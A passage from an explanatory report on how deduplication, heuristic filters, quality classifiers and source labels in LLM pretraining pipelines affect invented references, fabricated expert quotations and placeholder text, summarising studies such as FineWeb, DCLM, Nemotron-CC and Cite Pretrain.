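Exact matching can also leave fragments behind. In the pair of 300-word pages, the shared passages between the changed words are about 60 words long, so exact matching would cut them from one page and leave only a surname, a town, a product and a month. To remove such fragments from the data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a program that also deletes short pieces of text between two long repeated passages. This removes the stray surname, but it would also remove a real speaker's name. They say their method, unlike earlier suffix-array methods, always keeps at least one copy of a repeated passage.

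Deduplication can also remove a correct attribution and keep a wrong one. Suppose nine of ten near-identical pages credit a remark to the right person and one credits it to the wrong person. Without deduplication, the correct name would appear in the training data nine times as often as the wrong one. FineWeb keeps one page at random, so there is a one-in-ten chance that only the wrong name survives. Ettinger and colleagues keep the page that Common Crawl saved most recently, which would favor a new site that had copied an old story and changed the speaker.

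### Repetition and copying

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how the number of copies of a text in the training data affects how often a model reproduces it. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often training sequences appeared in the output. The models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

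They also generated a million samples from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The one trained on ordinary C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, while the one trained on C4 without exact repeats reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

The Van der Geer reference has hundreds of copies, so it is a likely candidate for copying, but neither of the usual methods would remove many of them. MinHash keeps all the papers that cite it because they are otherwise different. The reference is roughly 50 tokens long, which is at the edge of Lee and colleagues' threshold and far below the 500 bytes that Ettinger and colleagues require. Exact matching would be more likely to catch it in papers that also kept Elsevier's sample book and book chapter, because the three references together make a longer passage.

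A method that works on paragraphs could remove the Van der Geer reference. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that records word sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact way to check for repeats, and discards a paragraph if more than 80% of its sequences are already recorded. If each entry in a reference list counted as a paragraph, this would delete nearly every copy of the reference after the first. It would also delete repeated references to real papers, because deduplication doesn't check whether a cited paper exists.

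Template pages that survive deduplication can still reinforce each other. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that planted ten versions of a passage in a model's training data and measured how well one could tell that the model had trained on it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.90 for ten identical copies and 0.87 when each version had four tokens replaced. With about a third of the tokens replaced, the score was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a passage that appeared only once. The effect persisted even when the replacements were spaced out so that the versions shared no run of 50 tokens. The 100-word testimonial is this kind of text. It usually gets past both methods, and a model may memorize its wording almost as well as if every copy were identical.

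### When removing more makes a corpus worse

Penedo and colleagues began by deduplicating all 96 snapshots together, working from newest to oldest and removing from each snapshot whatever matched a newer one. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, a model trained on a sample of the remaining text was hardly better than one trained on text they had not deduplicated.

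They looked for the reason in a snapshot from late 2013. They trained one model on the roughly 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication, and another on 171 billion tokens from the text they had removed, after deduplicating that text on its own. The removed text produced the better model. In the samples they read, the surviving text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting.

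A likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online. Later crawls save them again, so the 2013 copy counts as a duplicate, while a spam page that soon disappeared is unique. The good pages were still in the newer snapshots, but junk now made up more of the total.

Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better results. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing small clusters can do harm. They also tried removing repeated web addresses, repeated lines and repeated groups of three lines across all the snapshots, but every variant made the models worse.

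Their tests measured common sense and general knowledge, not invented sources, but the same thing could happen to scattered fabrications. A story that quotes an imaginary EFF expert may exist in only one version, so deduplication would keep it while removing copies of genuine reporting. Ettinger and colleagues removed 75% of their web documents as duplicates. If none of the removed documents were pages with one-off fabrications, the share of such pages would have quadrupled, for example from one in 1,000 to four in 1,000. This is an extreme case, because other sites copy fabricated stories too.

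### Open corpora since 2025

Ettinger and colleagues started deduplication for Olmo 3 with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and MinHash reduced these to 9.8 billion. They then cut repeated passages, which removed another 14% of the text but few whole documents. To make the work manageable, they divided the documents into 32 parts for MinHash and 57 for repeated passages, so they would have missed near-copies that landed in different parts.

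They deduplicated academic PDFs less aggressively, using FineWeb's MinHash settings with no further check, and removed only 2.3% of 160 million documents. Nearly all the papers that share a phantom reference would therefore have stayed in the data.

After removing repeats, the model's developers put some back. They trained the model up to seven times on the web pages with the highest quality scores. They also included 50.8 billion tokens of arXiv papers from a collection of 21.4 billion, so the average paper appeared more than twice. The model may therefore train more than once on a reference that occurs only once in the collection. However, the arXiv collection ends in April 2023, before invented references became common there.

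*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to many languages, also keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates and uses the cluster's original size to decide which pages to repeat in training. This repetition improved results even in languages where deduplication had helped little. However, cluster size alone can't distinguish an article that many sites reprint from a template like the flight advertisement, because both form large clusters.

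The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes exact copies, uses MinHash to find likely near-copies, and then compares those pairs word by word. It keeps the higher-ranked document from each pair, based on source and quality. This could protect attributions better than a random choice if original publishers rank above the sites that copy them. The developers accept that the process will wrongly remove some documents.

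None of these pipelines catches a thorough rewrite. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that deduplicated corpora still contain paraphrased templates and pages that make the same points in other words. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), such pages affect the training of more capable models much as exact copies do. Ten rewritten stories about the same imaginary expert might therefore affect a large model much like ten copies of one story, although the study did not test invented people.

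### Does deduplication change how often models invent sources?

Deduplication could make a model less likely to repeat false references but more likely to invent new ones. With fewer copies of a false reference in the training data, a model is less likely to memorize it. But deduplication also removes copies of true facts, which can raise the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once. In the earlier imaginary field with 1,000 references, 5% of the references were to papers mentioned only once. If a program kept a single copy of each reference, all 130 papers would be mentioned only once, and the rate would be 100%. Real pipelines remove far fewer repeated references, because the references are scattered through different papers. Kalai and Vempala's bound also assumes that the training data is a random sample, which a deduplicated list is not.

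In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the effect of repeating training examples. They generated 10,000 biographies of imaginary people, with details such as birth date, hometown and employer, and fine-tuned small models on samples in which some biographies appeared more often than others. In the last third of training, they repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate of T5-Small, the smallest model, fell by about 40%, and its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same.

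Their explanation is that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so more of its output is things it has learned well and less is guesswork. In Kalai and Vempala's terms, the model hallucinates less because it is less well calibrated.

The result was much weaker for two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples early in training reduced their hallucination rate by only 8 to 10%, and repeating them late increased it. Repeating them at both stages made no difference to any of the models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reran another of Miao and Kearns's experiments, which used facts about movies and a simple model that predicts each item from the one before it. Repetition reduced hallucination there too, but only modestly, and repeating more facts did not always reduce it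 further.

Miao and Kearns say their findings challenge the practice of deduplicating everything. They caution that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that they tested only structured facts. Their training examples were all true by design. Repeated text on the web may include the Van der Geer reference, and a model that became overconfident about it would recommend a nonexistent article more often.

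The evidence for real citations is only correlational. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarizes a study of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated. Fewer than about half were real, and about 90% of those were to papers among the most-cited tenth in their field. In *GhostCite* (2026), the references that models gave most consistently were to famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a network for analyzing images.

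*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* likewise found that GPT-4.1's references were more accurate for more-cited papers. All this fits the idea that models learn real references through repetition, but the results could partly reflect a tendency to recommend well-known work. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes only the number of copies.

Lee and colleagues' models could provide a rough test, because they differ mainly in deduplication and someone could ask each of them for references. But with only 1.5 billion parameters, they would probably invent nearly all the references they gave. A better test would train two larger models, one on a copy of the corpus with repeats of genuine references removed, and the other on a copy with repeats of phantom references removed. If Miao and Kearns's result carries over to citations, the first model would invent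 more references than one trained on the original corpus. The second would stop recommending the Van der Geer article, but might invent just as many references of its own.

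## What do filters and quality classifiers catch?

Filters catch some placeholders, mainly by searching for fixed strings such as "lorem ipsum" or by dropping lines that don't look like sentences. They rarely catch invented sources, because the standard steps are based on a page's layout, style and subject and don't check whether the people and works it names exist. Some steps can even separate a genuine quotation from the speaker's name.

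### Extracting the text

A saved web page's code contains the article along with menus, cookie notices and footers. A program called an extractor selects the parts to keep. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three extractors that the developers of large open corpora use. jusText splits the page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its share of links and how many common words, such as "the", it contains. Trafilatura has broader rules meant to keep lists, tables and comments, and it can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse applies simpler rules to the page's code and is much faster.

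Models trained on the three versions got similar scores on standard tests, but the versions contained different pages. When the researchers ran the same filters on all three, 61% of the pages that passed did so with only one extractor. Combining the three sets gave up to 71% more text. It also makes a page with an invented expert more likely to get into the corpus, because the page only has to pass the filters with one of the extractors.

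A name under a testimonial, such as "Maria Lopez, Leeds", is short and has no common words, so by jusText's criteria it looks more like a menu item than like the quotation above it. If jusText dropped the name, the quotation would be left without a speaker. Li, Gardner and colleagues did not look for such cases, but they found that jusText usually removes tables and that trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of table cells. A quotation with its speaker in the next cell could therefore lose the speaker. A satirical site could also lose a footer explaining that its quotations are made up.

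### Rules that remove placeholders

Many pipelines still use rules from C4 and from the corpus behind DeepMind's language model Gopher. According to Dodge and colleagues, C4's rules drop any line that has fewer than three words or does not end in punctuation. They discard any page that has fewer than five sentences or contains "lorem ipsum". They also discard pages with a curly bracket, which is common in code but also marks unfilled slots in many website templates.

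*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes two more rules. One requires a page to contain at least two occurrences of common English words, from a list of eight that includes "the", "of" and "with". The other, which comes from Gopher, discards a page if too many of its lines, paragraphs or phrases repeat.

The table applies these rules to some typical cases.

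| Text on the page | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One block of lorem ipsum on an otherwise normal page | C4, "lorem ipsum" | The whole page goes |
| "{{author_name}}" | C4, curly bracket | The whole page goes |
| "[Your Name]" on its own line | C4, short lines | The line goes and the letter stays |
| "Dear [Name], thank you for your order." | None | The line stays |
| "Happy Customer" under a testimonial | C4, short lines | The speaker goes and the quotation stays |

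C4's line rule would remove a real speaker's name in the same way. In a reference list, it would keep an entry that ends in a period and drop one that ends in a web address, whether or not the cited work exists. Gopher's repetition rule applies only within a page. It could remove a page that repeats a testimonial ten times, but not the plumbing company's four hundred town pages if the promise appears only once on each.

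While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues measured how much text each C4 rule removed from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. The end-punctuation rule removed about 30% of the tokens and the curly-bracket rule 2.8%, but the lorem ipsum rule removed less than 0.5%. This last figure, one of the few available measurements of placeholder text, is an upper limit for lorem ipsum because the rule discards whole pages and the researchers had already filtered and deduplicated the snapshot.

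FineWeb adopted all of these rules except the one on end punctuation, which removed too much. Instead, it discarded pages on which at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation. FineWeb can therefore keep a line such as "Maria Lopez, bakery owner, Leeds", which C4 would drop. Two other new rules discard pages with too much repeated text or too many short lines. Together, the three new rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

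### How a quality classifier scores a page

To build a quality classifier, developers collect examples of good text and of ordinary web text, then train a small model to tell them apart. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a page *x* the score

score(*x*) = *p*(*x* in good text) / [*p*(*x* in good text) + *p*(*x* in web text)],

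where each *p* is the probability of the page under that kind of text. If a page is four times as probable in the good text as on the ordinary web, its score is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Replacing a real expert's name with an invented one would hardly change either probability, so it would hardly change the score.

The choice of good examples therefore matters a great deal. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a corpus called DCLM-Baseline with fastText, a simple program that weighs single words and word pairs. Their good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half ordinary web pages, and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on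 those pages scored 41.0 on 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Keeping 20% instead of 10% lowered the score to 38.7.

*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise this classifier's score the most, including "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally" and "assistant". These words are common in chatbots' answers, so the classifier may score machine-written pages higher than equally good human-written ones, though the list alone doesn't prove it.

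FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, uses a different kind of label. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The model added a point for each level a page reached. The first point required some basic information on an educational topic, and the third required coherent text that introduces concepts from the school curriculum. The scale gave no points for accuracy or real sources. The researchers told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favor technical pages such as research abstracts.

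They then trained a small model to predict these ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Training on these pages raised a language model's accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. The small model can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the reference list at the end of a long article doesn't affect its score unless a developer feeds in the article in parts.

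### Combining classifiers

Different classifiers choose very different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) combined DCLM's classifier with two new ones trained on language models' ratings of educational value. Each classifier sorted all the pages into 20 equal groups by score, and each page went into the highest group that any of the three gave it. The top group would have held 5% of the pages if the classifiers had agreed completely, and about 14% (1 − 0.95³) if their choices had been unrelated. It held 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that they agreed on little, although a share of tokens is not directly comparable to a share of pages.

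A model trained on the best part of the resulting corpus scored 59.0 on MMLU, while one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 53.4. But two of the developers' choices could let more bad text through. They stopped applying heuristic rules to high-scoring pages because the rules had removed 18% of the high-quality text, so a well-written page with one leftover placeholder might stay in the corpus. They also had a language model rewrite low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia, which turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. The rewriting was meant to remove noise and errors while preserving useful information, but the model worked only from the page itself, so it could improve the prose around an invented expert's quotation and leave the quotation in place.

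Newer classifiers differ mainly in how developers choose the good examples. *MiniCPM4* (2025) looks for examples that improve a language model trained on them. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) compared four classifiers on small models in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*. BETR, which favors pages that resemble benchmark questions, did best, with an average score of 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for a classifier that used DCLM's good examples. *FLUX* keeps a page if either a DCLM-style or a BETR-style classifier accepts it, which leaves about 27% of the tokens. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reuses FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions but chooses which pages to rate in a new way, and reports better results than random selection on eight tasks.

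*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) applies a classifier to single lines. GPT-4o mini labeled a sample of lines from FineWeb, and a smaller model learned to recognize the bad ones. GPT-2 models trained on the cleaned text did better on a test of common sense, even with up to 25% less data. A filter like this could delete a stray "[Your Name]" and keep the rest of the page. It might also delete a line that names a speaker, since such lines often look like leftover text.

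### One invented expert, every stage

In a hypothetical 400-word news story about later school start times, "Dr. Elena Vasquez, a sleep researcher" explains why teenagers need more sleep, but no such researcher exists. The page has a headline, a short byline and ten paragraphs, each on one line.

| Stage | What it examines | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Long paragraphs with few links | The story stays, though the byline may go |
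| C4's rules | Forbidden strings, number of sentences, line endings | The story stays without its headline and byline |
| Gopher's rule and the common-word rule | Repetition and common words | The story stays |
| FineWeb's own rules | 10 of 12 lines (83%) end in punctuation, and 1 of 12 (8%) is short | The story stays |
| Deduplication | Copies on other pages | The story stays if it is unique |
| DCLM's classifier | Resemblance to helpful answers | Uncertain, since only 10% of pages stay |
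| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Value for teaching | The story probably goes |

If FineWeb-Edu's classifier removed this page, the reason would be that a short news story has little value in a classroom. It would probably remove the same story if the researcher were real. A clear, well-organized explainer called "Why do teenagers sleep late?" would be more likely to pass the filter, even with the invented quotation.

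The page would probably stay in the full version of Nemotron-CC whatever its score, because that corpus includes all the quality levels. The developers use the scores to decide how much of each level to train on.

### What the scores measure

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects the score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

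They also had students rate 100 pages using the instructions that Penedo and colleagues gave to Llama. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's, so part of the problem may lie in the labels and not in the classifier trained on them. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Nait Saada and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way, in work that first appeared as *The Data-Quality Illusion*. When they filtered training data more strictly, models' scores on science questions generally rose. But the models often got worse at predicting the good examples themselves, and some did worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers explain that the classifier favors pages unlike the ordinary web, which include only some of the good examples.

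They then proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. If one text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean text should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. This mostly held when they made the dirty text by shuffling tokens, but not when a classifier had ranked the pages. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect style and subject. They define quality by how easily a model learns from text, so even a classifier that passed the test might accept well-written falsehoods.

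People's judgments of writing don't predict a corpus's usefulness well either. In *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024), van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues had professional linguists rate paragraphs from four web corpora in smaller European languages. The linguists rated the OSCAR corpus highly, but models trained further on it did worst. Models trained further on CC100, which had lower ratings, did best. The rating scale covered only whether a paragraph was in the right language and publishable, meaning free of mistakes in language and formatting.

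### Does filtering make models more truthful?

The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) states that factual errors in training data reappear in models' output as hallucinations. This is plausible, but the classifier studies above do not test it. They mostly report scores on exams and reasoning tasks, and a model can improve on a science exam while inventing as many references as before.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a suitable experiment for fine-tuning, which follows pretraining. The researchers take documents written by people or a language model, remove the claims that a filter judges incorrect, and merge the rest into new training documents. They then fine-tune models on different versions and measure how often each hallucinates. A brief search found no equivalent experiment on the filters that developers use for pretraining data.

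A first test could compare models like those of Li, Fang and colleagues, who trained some on text filtered only by rules and others of the same size on text that also had to pass a classifier. Researchers could ask both kinds of model for references and count the ones that don't exist.

It is hard to predict which would do better. A strict filter removes many mentions of genuine papers. If FineWeb-Edu's 9% were a random sample, a paper with 200 mentions in FineWeb would have about 17 left, and models seem to need many mentions to reproduce a reference correctly. But Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted academic papers better than models trained on FineWeb, despite the filter's instruction to focus on school-level knowledge. The filter may therefore keep more than 9% of the mentions of genuine papers.

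Filtering may also matter less as training gets longer. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted held-out text better when trained on the unfiltered sample. Large models also benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. They estimate that for a full 240-trillion-token crawl, using no filter might become the best choice at about 10³⁰ computing operations.

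They mention that false content that looks identical to high-quality data could still do harm. They did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl, but their sample came from crawls made before 2023, when language models had written very little of the web. They also mainly measured how well a model predicts text. By that measure, a model gains nothing from leaving out an invented reference, and it scores better if it predicts one that appears in the test text.

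### Checking the source itself

The closest these studies come to checking sources is filtering pages by their links. Li, Fang and colleagues kept only the top 20% of pages by PageRank. This could reduce machine-written text, which Visokay and colleagues found to be less common on well-linked sites. But the model trained on the filtered pages scored 26.1 on the 22 tasks, compared with 27.5 without the filter and 30.2 with the fastText classifier. A link filter also does little to remove invented quotations in well-known newspapers, and it would remove many honest small sites.

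A more direct filter would look up every reference in an index of published works, as Zhao and colleagues did in their audit of scientific papers. C4, FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC do not include this step. Rushank Goyal's student project looked up references to reward a model during post-training, not to clean a corpus.

The main difficulty is false alarms. Imagine a collection in which 0.4% of the references are invented and another 1% are genuine but missing from the index. Even if the filter caught every invented reference, about 71% of those it flagged (1 of every 1.4) would be real. If the developers dropped every paper with a flagged reference, and each paper had 30 references with errors scattered at random, they would lose

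1 − (1 − 0.014)³⁰ ≈ 34%

of the papers. Only about 11% of the papers would contain an invented reference.

Deleting single entries would do less damage. The developers would lose 1% of the genuine references, and most of those would be to obscure works that a model would be unlikely to remember. But the paper's text would still cite the deleted entry by number or author, so the developers would have to remove that citation too. This could leave a claim with no source, which is better than a false source but doesn't teach a model where the claim came from.

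The work required depends mostly on how thoroughly the developers check unmatched titles. The academic collection for Olmo 3 had 160 million documents before deduplication. With 30 references each, that would be 4.8 billion lookups, which a computing cluster could run against its own copy of an index. If 1.54% remained unmatched, as in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the developers would have to look for 74 million titles elsewhere. At one web search per second, that would take more than two years, so they would need to run many searches at once or accept more false alarms. For comparison, Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to score all of FineWeb for educational value.

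No such index exists for quotations, but a filter could check whether an organization's website lists an expert who, according to a story, works there. This check would have exposed the five invented EFF experts, though it would also flag former employees and anyone whose employer doesn't publish a staff list.

A Google Scholar lookup would probably miss the Van der Geer reference, but a rule could easily remove it by searching for its title, just as C4's rule searches for "lorem ipsum". The rule should delete the reference and keep the rest of the page, because most of the papers that cite it are otherwise genuine. Developers could do the same for other widely copied fake references once somebody has identified them, but a list of known titles would not catch references newly invented by a chatbot.

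## Does labeling training text with its source help?

Source labels help small models learn more facts from text of mixed quality, and models can learn to rely on one label more than another. No published tests seem to measure whether labels make a model invent fewer citations or quotations. A label also shows only where a page came from, so it can't help a model spot an invented expert in a reputable newspaper.

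A filter has to keep or drop each page. Labeling keeps the doubtful pages and puts a note of their source, such as the site's address, in front of the text. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains why this could help. Without a label, a model has to guess the source *f* from the words so far, so its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

*p*(next word | text) = Σ *p*(next word | text, *f*) × *p*(*f* | text).

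Suppose a model would cite an invented expert 1% of the time on an encyclopedia page and 20% of the time on a site that mass-produces articles for advertising. If the text so far looks 90% likely to be from the encyclopedia, the chance of an invented expert is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A few sloppy sentences could lower the 90% to 50%, which would raise the chance to 10.5%. If a label names the encyclopedia, the chance stays at 1%.

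### Junk text and a single label

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much junk text reduces what a model learns. They generated biographies of imaginary people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer, and trained small models on them from scratch. They used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits of information it must have stored. Models stored about one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times and there was no junk.

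They then made these useful biographies only an eighth of the training tokens. The other seven-eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The table compares the results with those for 100 appearances and no junk.

| Junk (seven-eighths of tokens) | Label on useful text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful information stored |
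|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | No | 100 | As little as 1/20 |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| 1,000 people, repeated often | No | 100 | The same |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | The same |

A model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and labels. The label was one special token at the start of every useful biography. The model had no explanation of what the token meant, so it must have learned for itself that the text after the token was worth remembering.

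The junk was useless but not false, so the experiment shows how junk crowds out other facts, not how it misleads a model. Scattered invented references are like the junk about 100 million people, while the much-copied Van der Geer reference is more like the junk about 1,000. Invented references also make up far less than seven-eighths of any corpus, and no real label separates good text from bad as perfectly as the one in the experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li expect that adding domain names to web pages would work similarly, but they did not test it on real pages.

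### Web addresses in pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then omitted it for the last 10% so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, averaged 56.7 on ten tests. The same model trained without labels averaged 55.7 after 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7.

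One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misattributed lines. Labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. But training without labels on 240 billion tokens gave 37.8, as did stricter filtering, so the gain may come from better learning in general. Each score also comes from a single training run.

Replacing every domain name with a random string worked just as well. The model therefore benefited from knowing which pages came from the same site, and did not need recognizable names such as Wikipedia's. Less specific labels helped less. The average was 56.2 when the label was only the ending of the address, such as ".org".

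Later work also found that labels need to be specific to help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched models trained without them on 100 billion, but quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports faster learning only with fine-grained labels, and no extra benefit from combining two helpful kinds. A simple reliability score might therefore help little, although these studies measured general performance, not honesty about sources.

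Labels may even do harm when a prompt is short, and a request for a reference is often only a sentence long. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on artificial languages and found that they improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones. Models trained with labels were worse at working out from a few words what kind of text it was.

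Users can also put a web address in the prompt. Gao and colleagues found that their model scored 60.9 on a set of commonsense questions when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 with no address, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Addresses of nonexistent sites could also help, so a model can respond to a source label even when the attribution is fabricated. *Steerable by Design* sends labels through a separate channel that the text can't alter, but those labels describe the text's content, not its publisher.

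At least one large model was trained with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model's technical report, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the developers stopped training the model to predict the labels but kept showing them. They wanted the model to learn more efficiently, so their choice is little evidence about whether labels reduce invented sources.

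### Can a model learn which labels to trust?

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using two random strings as labels. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions of made-up aliases for famous people and on questions and answers about those aliases. Definitions with the first label were correct. If one said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the second label were wrong, so the answers about an alias did not fit the person named in its definition.

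The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each label, without any questions. Afterward, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable label. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later text, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the labels differently.

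The effect became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. But in one test, the model learned more from definitions with a third label it had never seen than from those with the reliable label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain this result, and they used only toy datasets.

In another test, the labels were less reliable, correctly marking definitions as right or wrong 95% of the time. The model still relied more on the label than on whether a definition fit the answers. It learned wrong definitions with the good label better than correct ones with the bad label. Similarly, a model could learn an invented quotation more readily if it appeared in a usually accurate newspaper.

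In this experiment, the answers gave the model evidence that some definitions were wrong. A corpus rarely contains similar evidence that a reference is invented. A model might instead learn to doubt a site's references from the site's other mistakes, such as wrong dates, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Marking the false text directly is not a reliable alternative. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found, as *Believe It or Not* did, that models come to believe claims even when the training documents flag them as false. In informal follow-up experiments by gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, the sentence "The document below is false" had little effect. Models believed the claims significantly less when the label credited the document to a known fiction author or said that a credible expert had called it false. If this holds up, a label that names a source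 may work better than one that only marks the text as false.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

A model can use a source label without being able to repeat it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to cite the documents it had learned from. They made 100,000 short documents about imaginary people and gave each a code built from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". After further pretraining the model on all the documents, they fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite their codes, then tested it on the other half.

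Putting the code once at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document and not to the individual facts. When the code followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of code was right for 47.3% of those answers. This placement made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single code at the end did work reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. The method also needed several shuffled copies of each document.

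Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried a similar method with titles instead of codes, on Wikipedia articles, Common Crawl pages, arXiv papers and a set of new fictional documents. Adding the title after each passage hardly helped. They then generated practice questions, some about what a named document says and others to be answered with the titles that support the answer. These added 2.75 billion tokens to a corpus of 390 million.

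The table shows how often citations named the right paper in answers to questions about arXiv papers. All the models had also been fine-tuned to cite.

| Model | No further pretraining | Titles after passages | With practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.0% | 1.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5% | 2.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 3.6% | 39.3% |

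Even the best of these models named the wrong paper in about 61% of its citations. For questions about Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved less, from 20.0% to 30.9%. It started higher partly because an article's title is often the name of its subject. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for its answers about arXiv papers, but none of its citations were right. That comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-4.1 had no list of allowed titles and the test accepted only one paper per question.

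Repeating the documents more often did not teach the model to name the sources of its own answers. On the fictional documents, extra repetition raised the share of full texts that the model could match to their titles from 27.0% to 74.6%, but the share of its own answers for which it could name the source fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With practice questions, the model matched 95.2% of full texts to their titles and named the source for 54.2% of its answers.

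In both studies, the models could cite only documents in the training corpus. As a model writes a title, the program blocks every token that does not continue a title in the corpus. The model therefore cannot invent a title, but it can still choose the wrong one. One of Huang and colleagues' models soundly explained why online communities decline as they grow, but three times cited a document about the far right in Canada. Another answer, about internet access in Boston, cited a document on smart cities that had a suitable title but did not support the claim.

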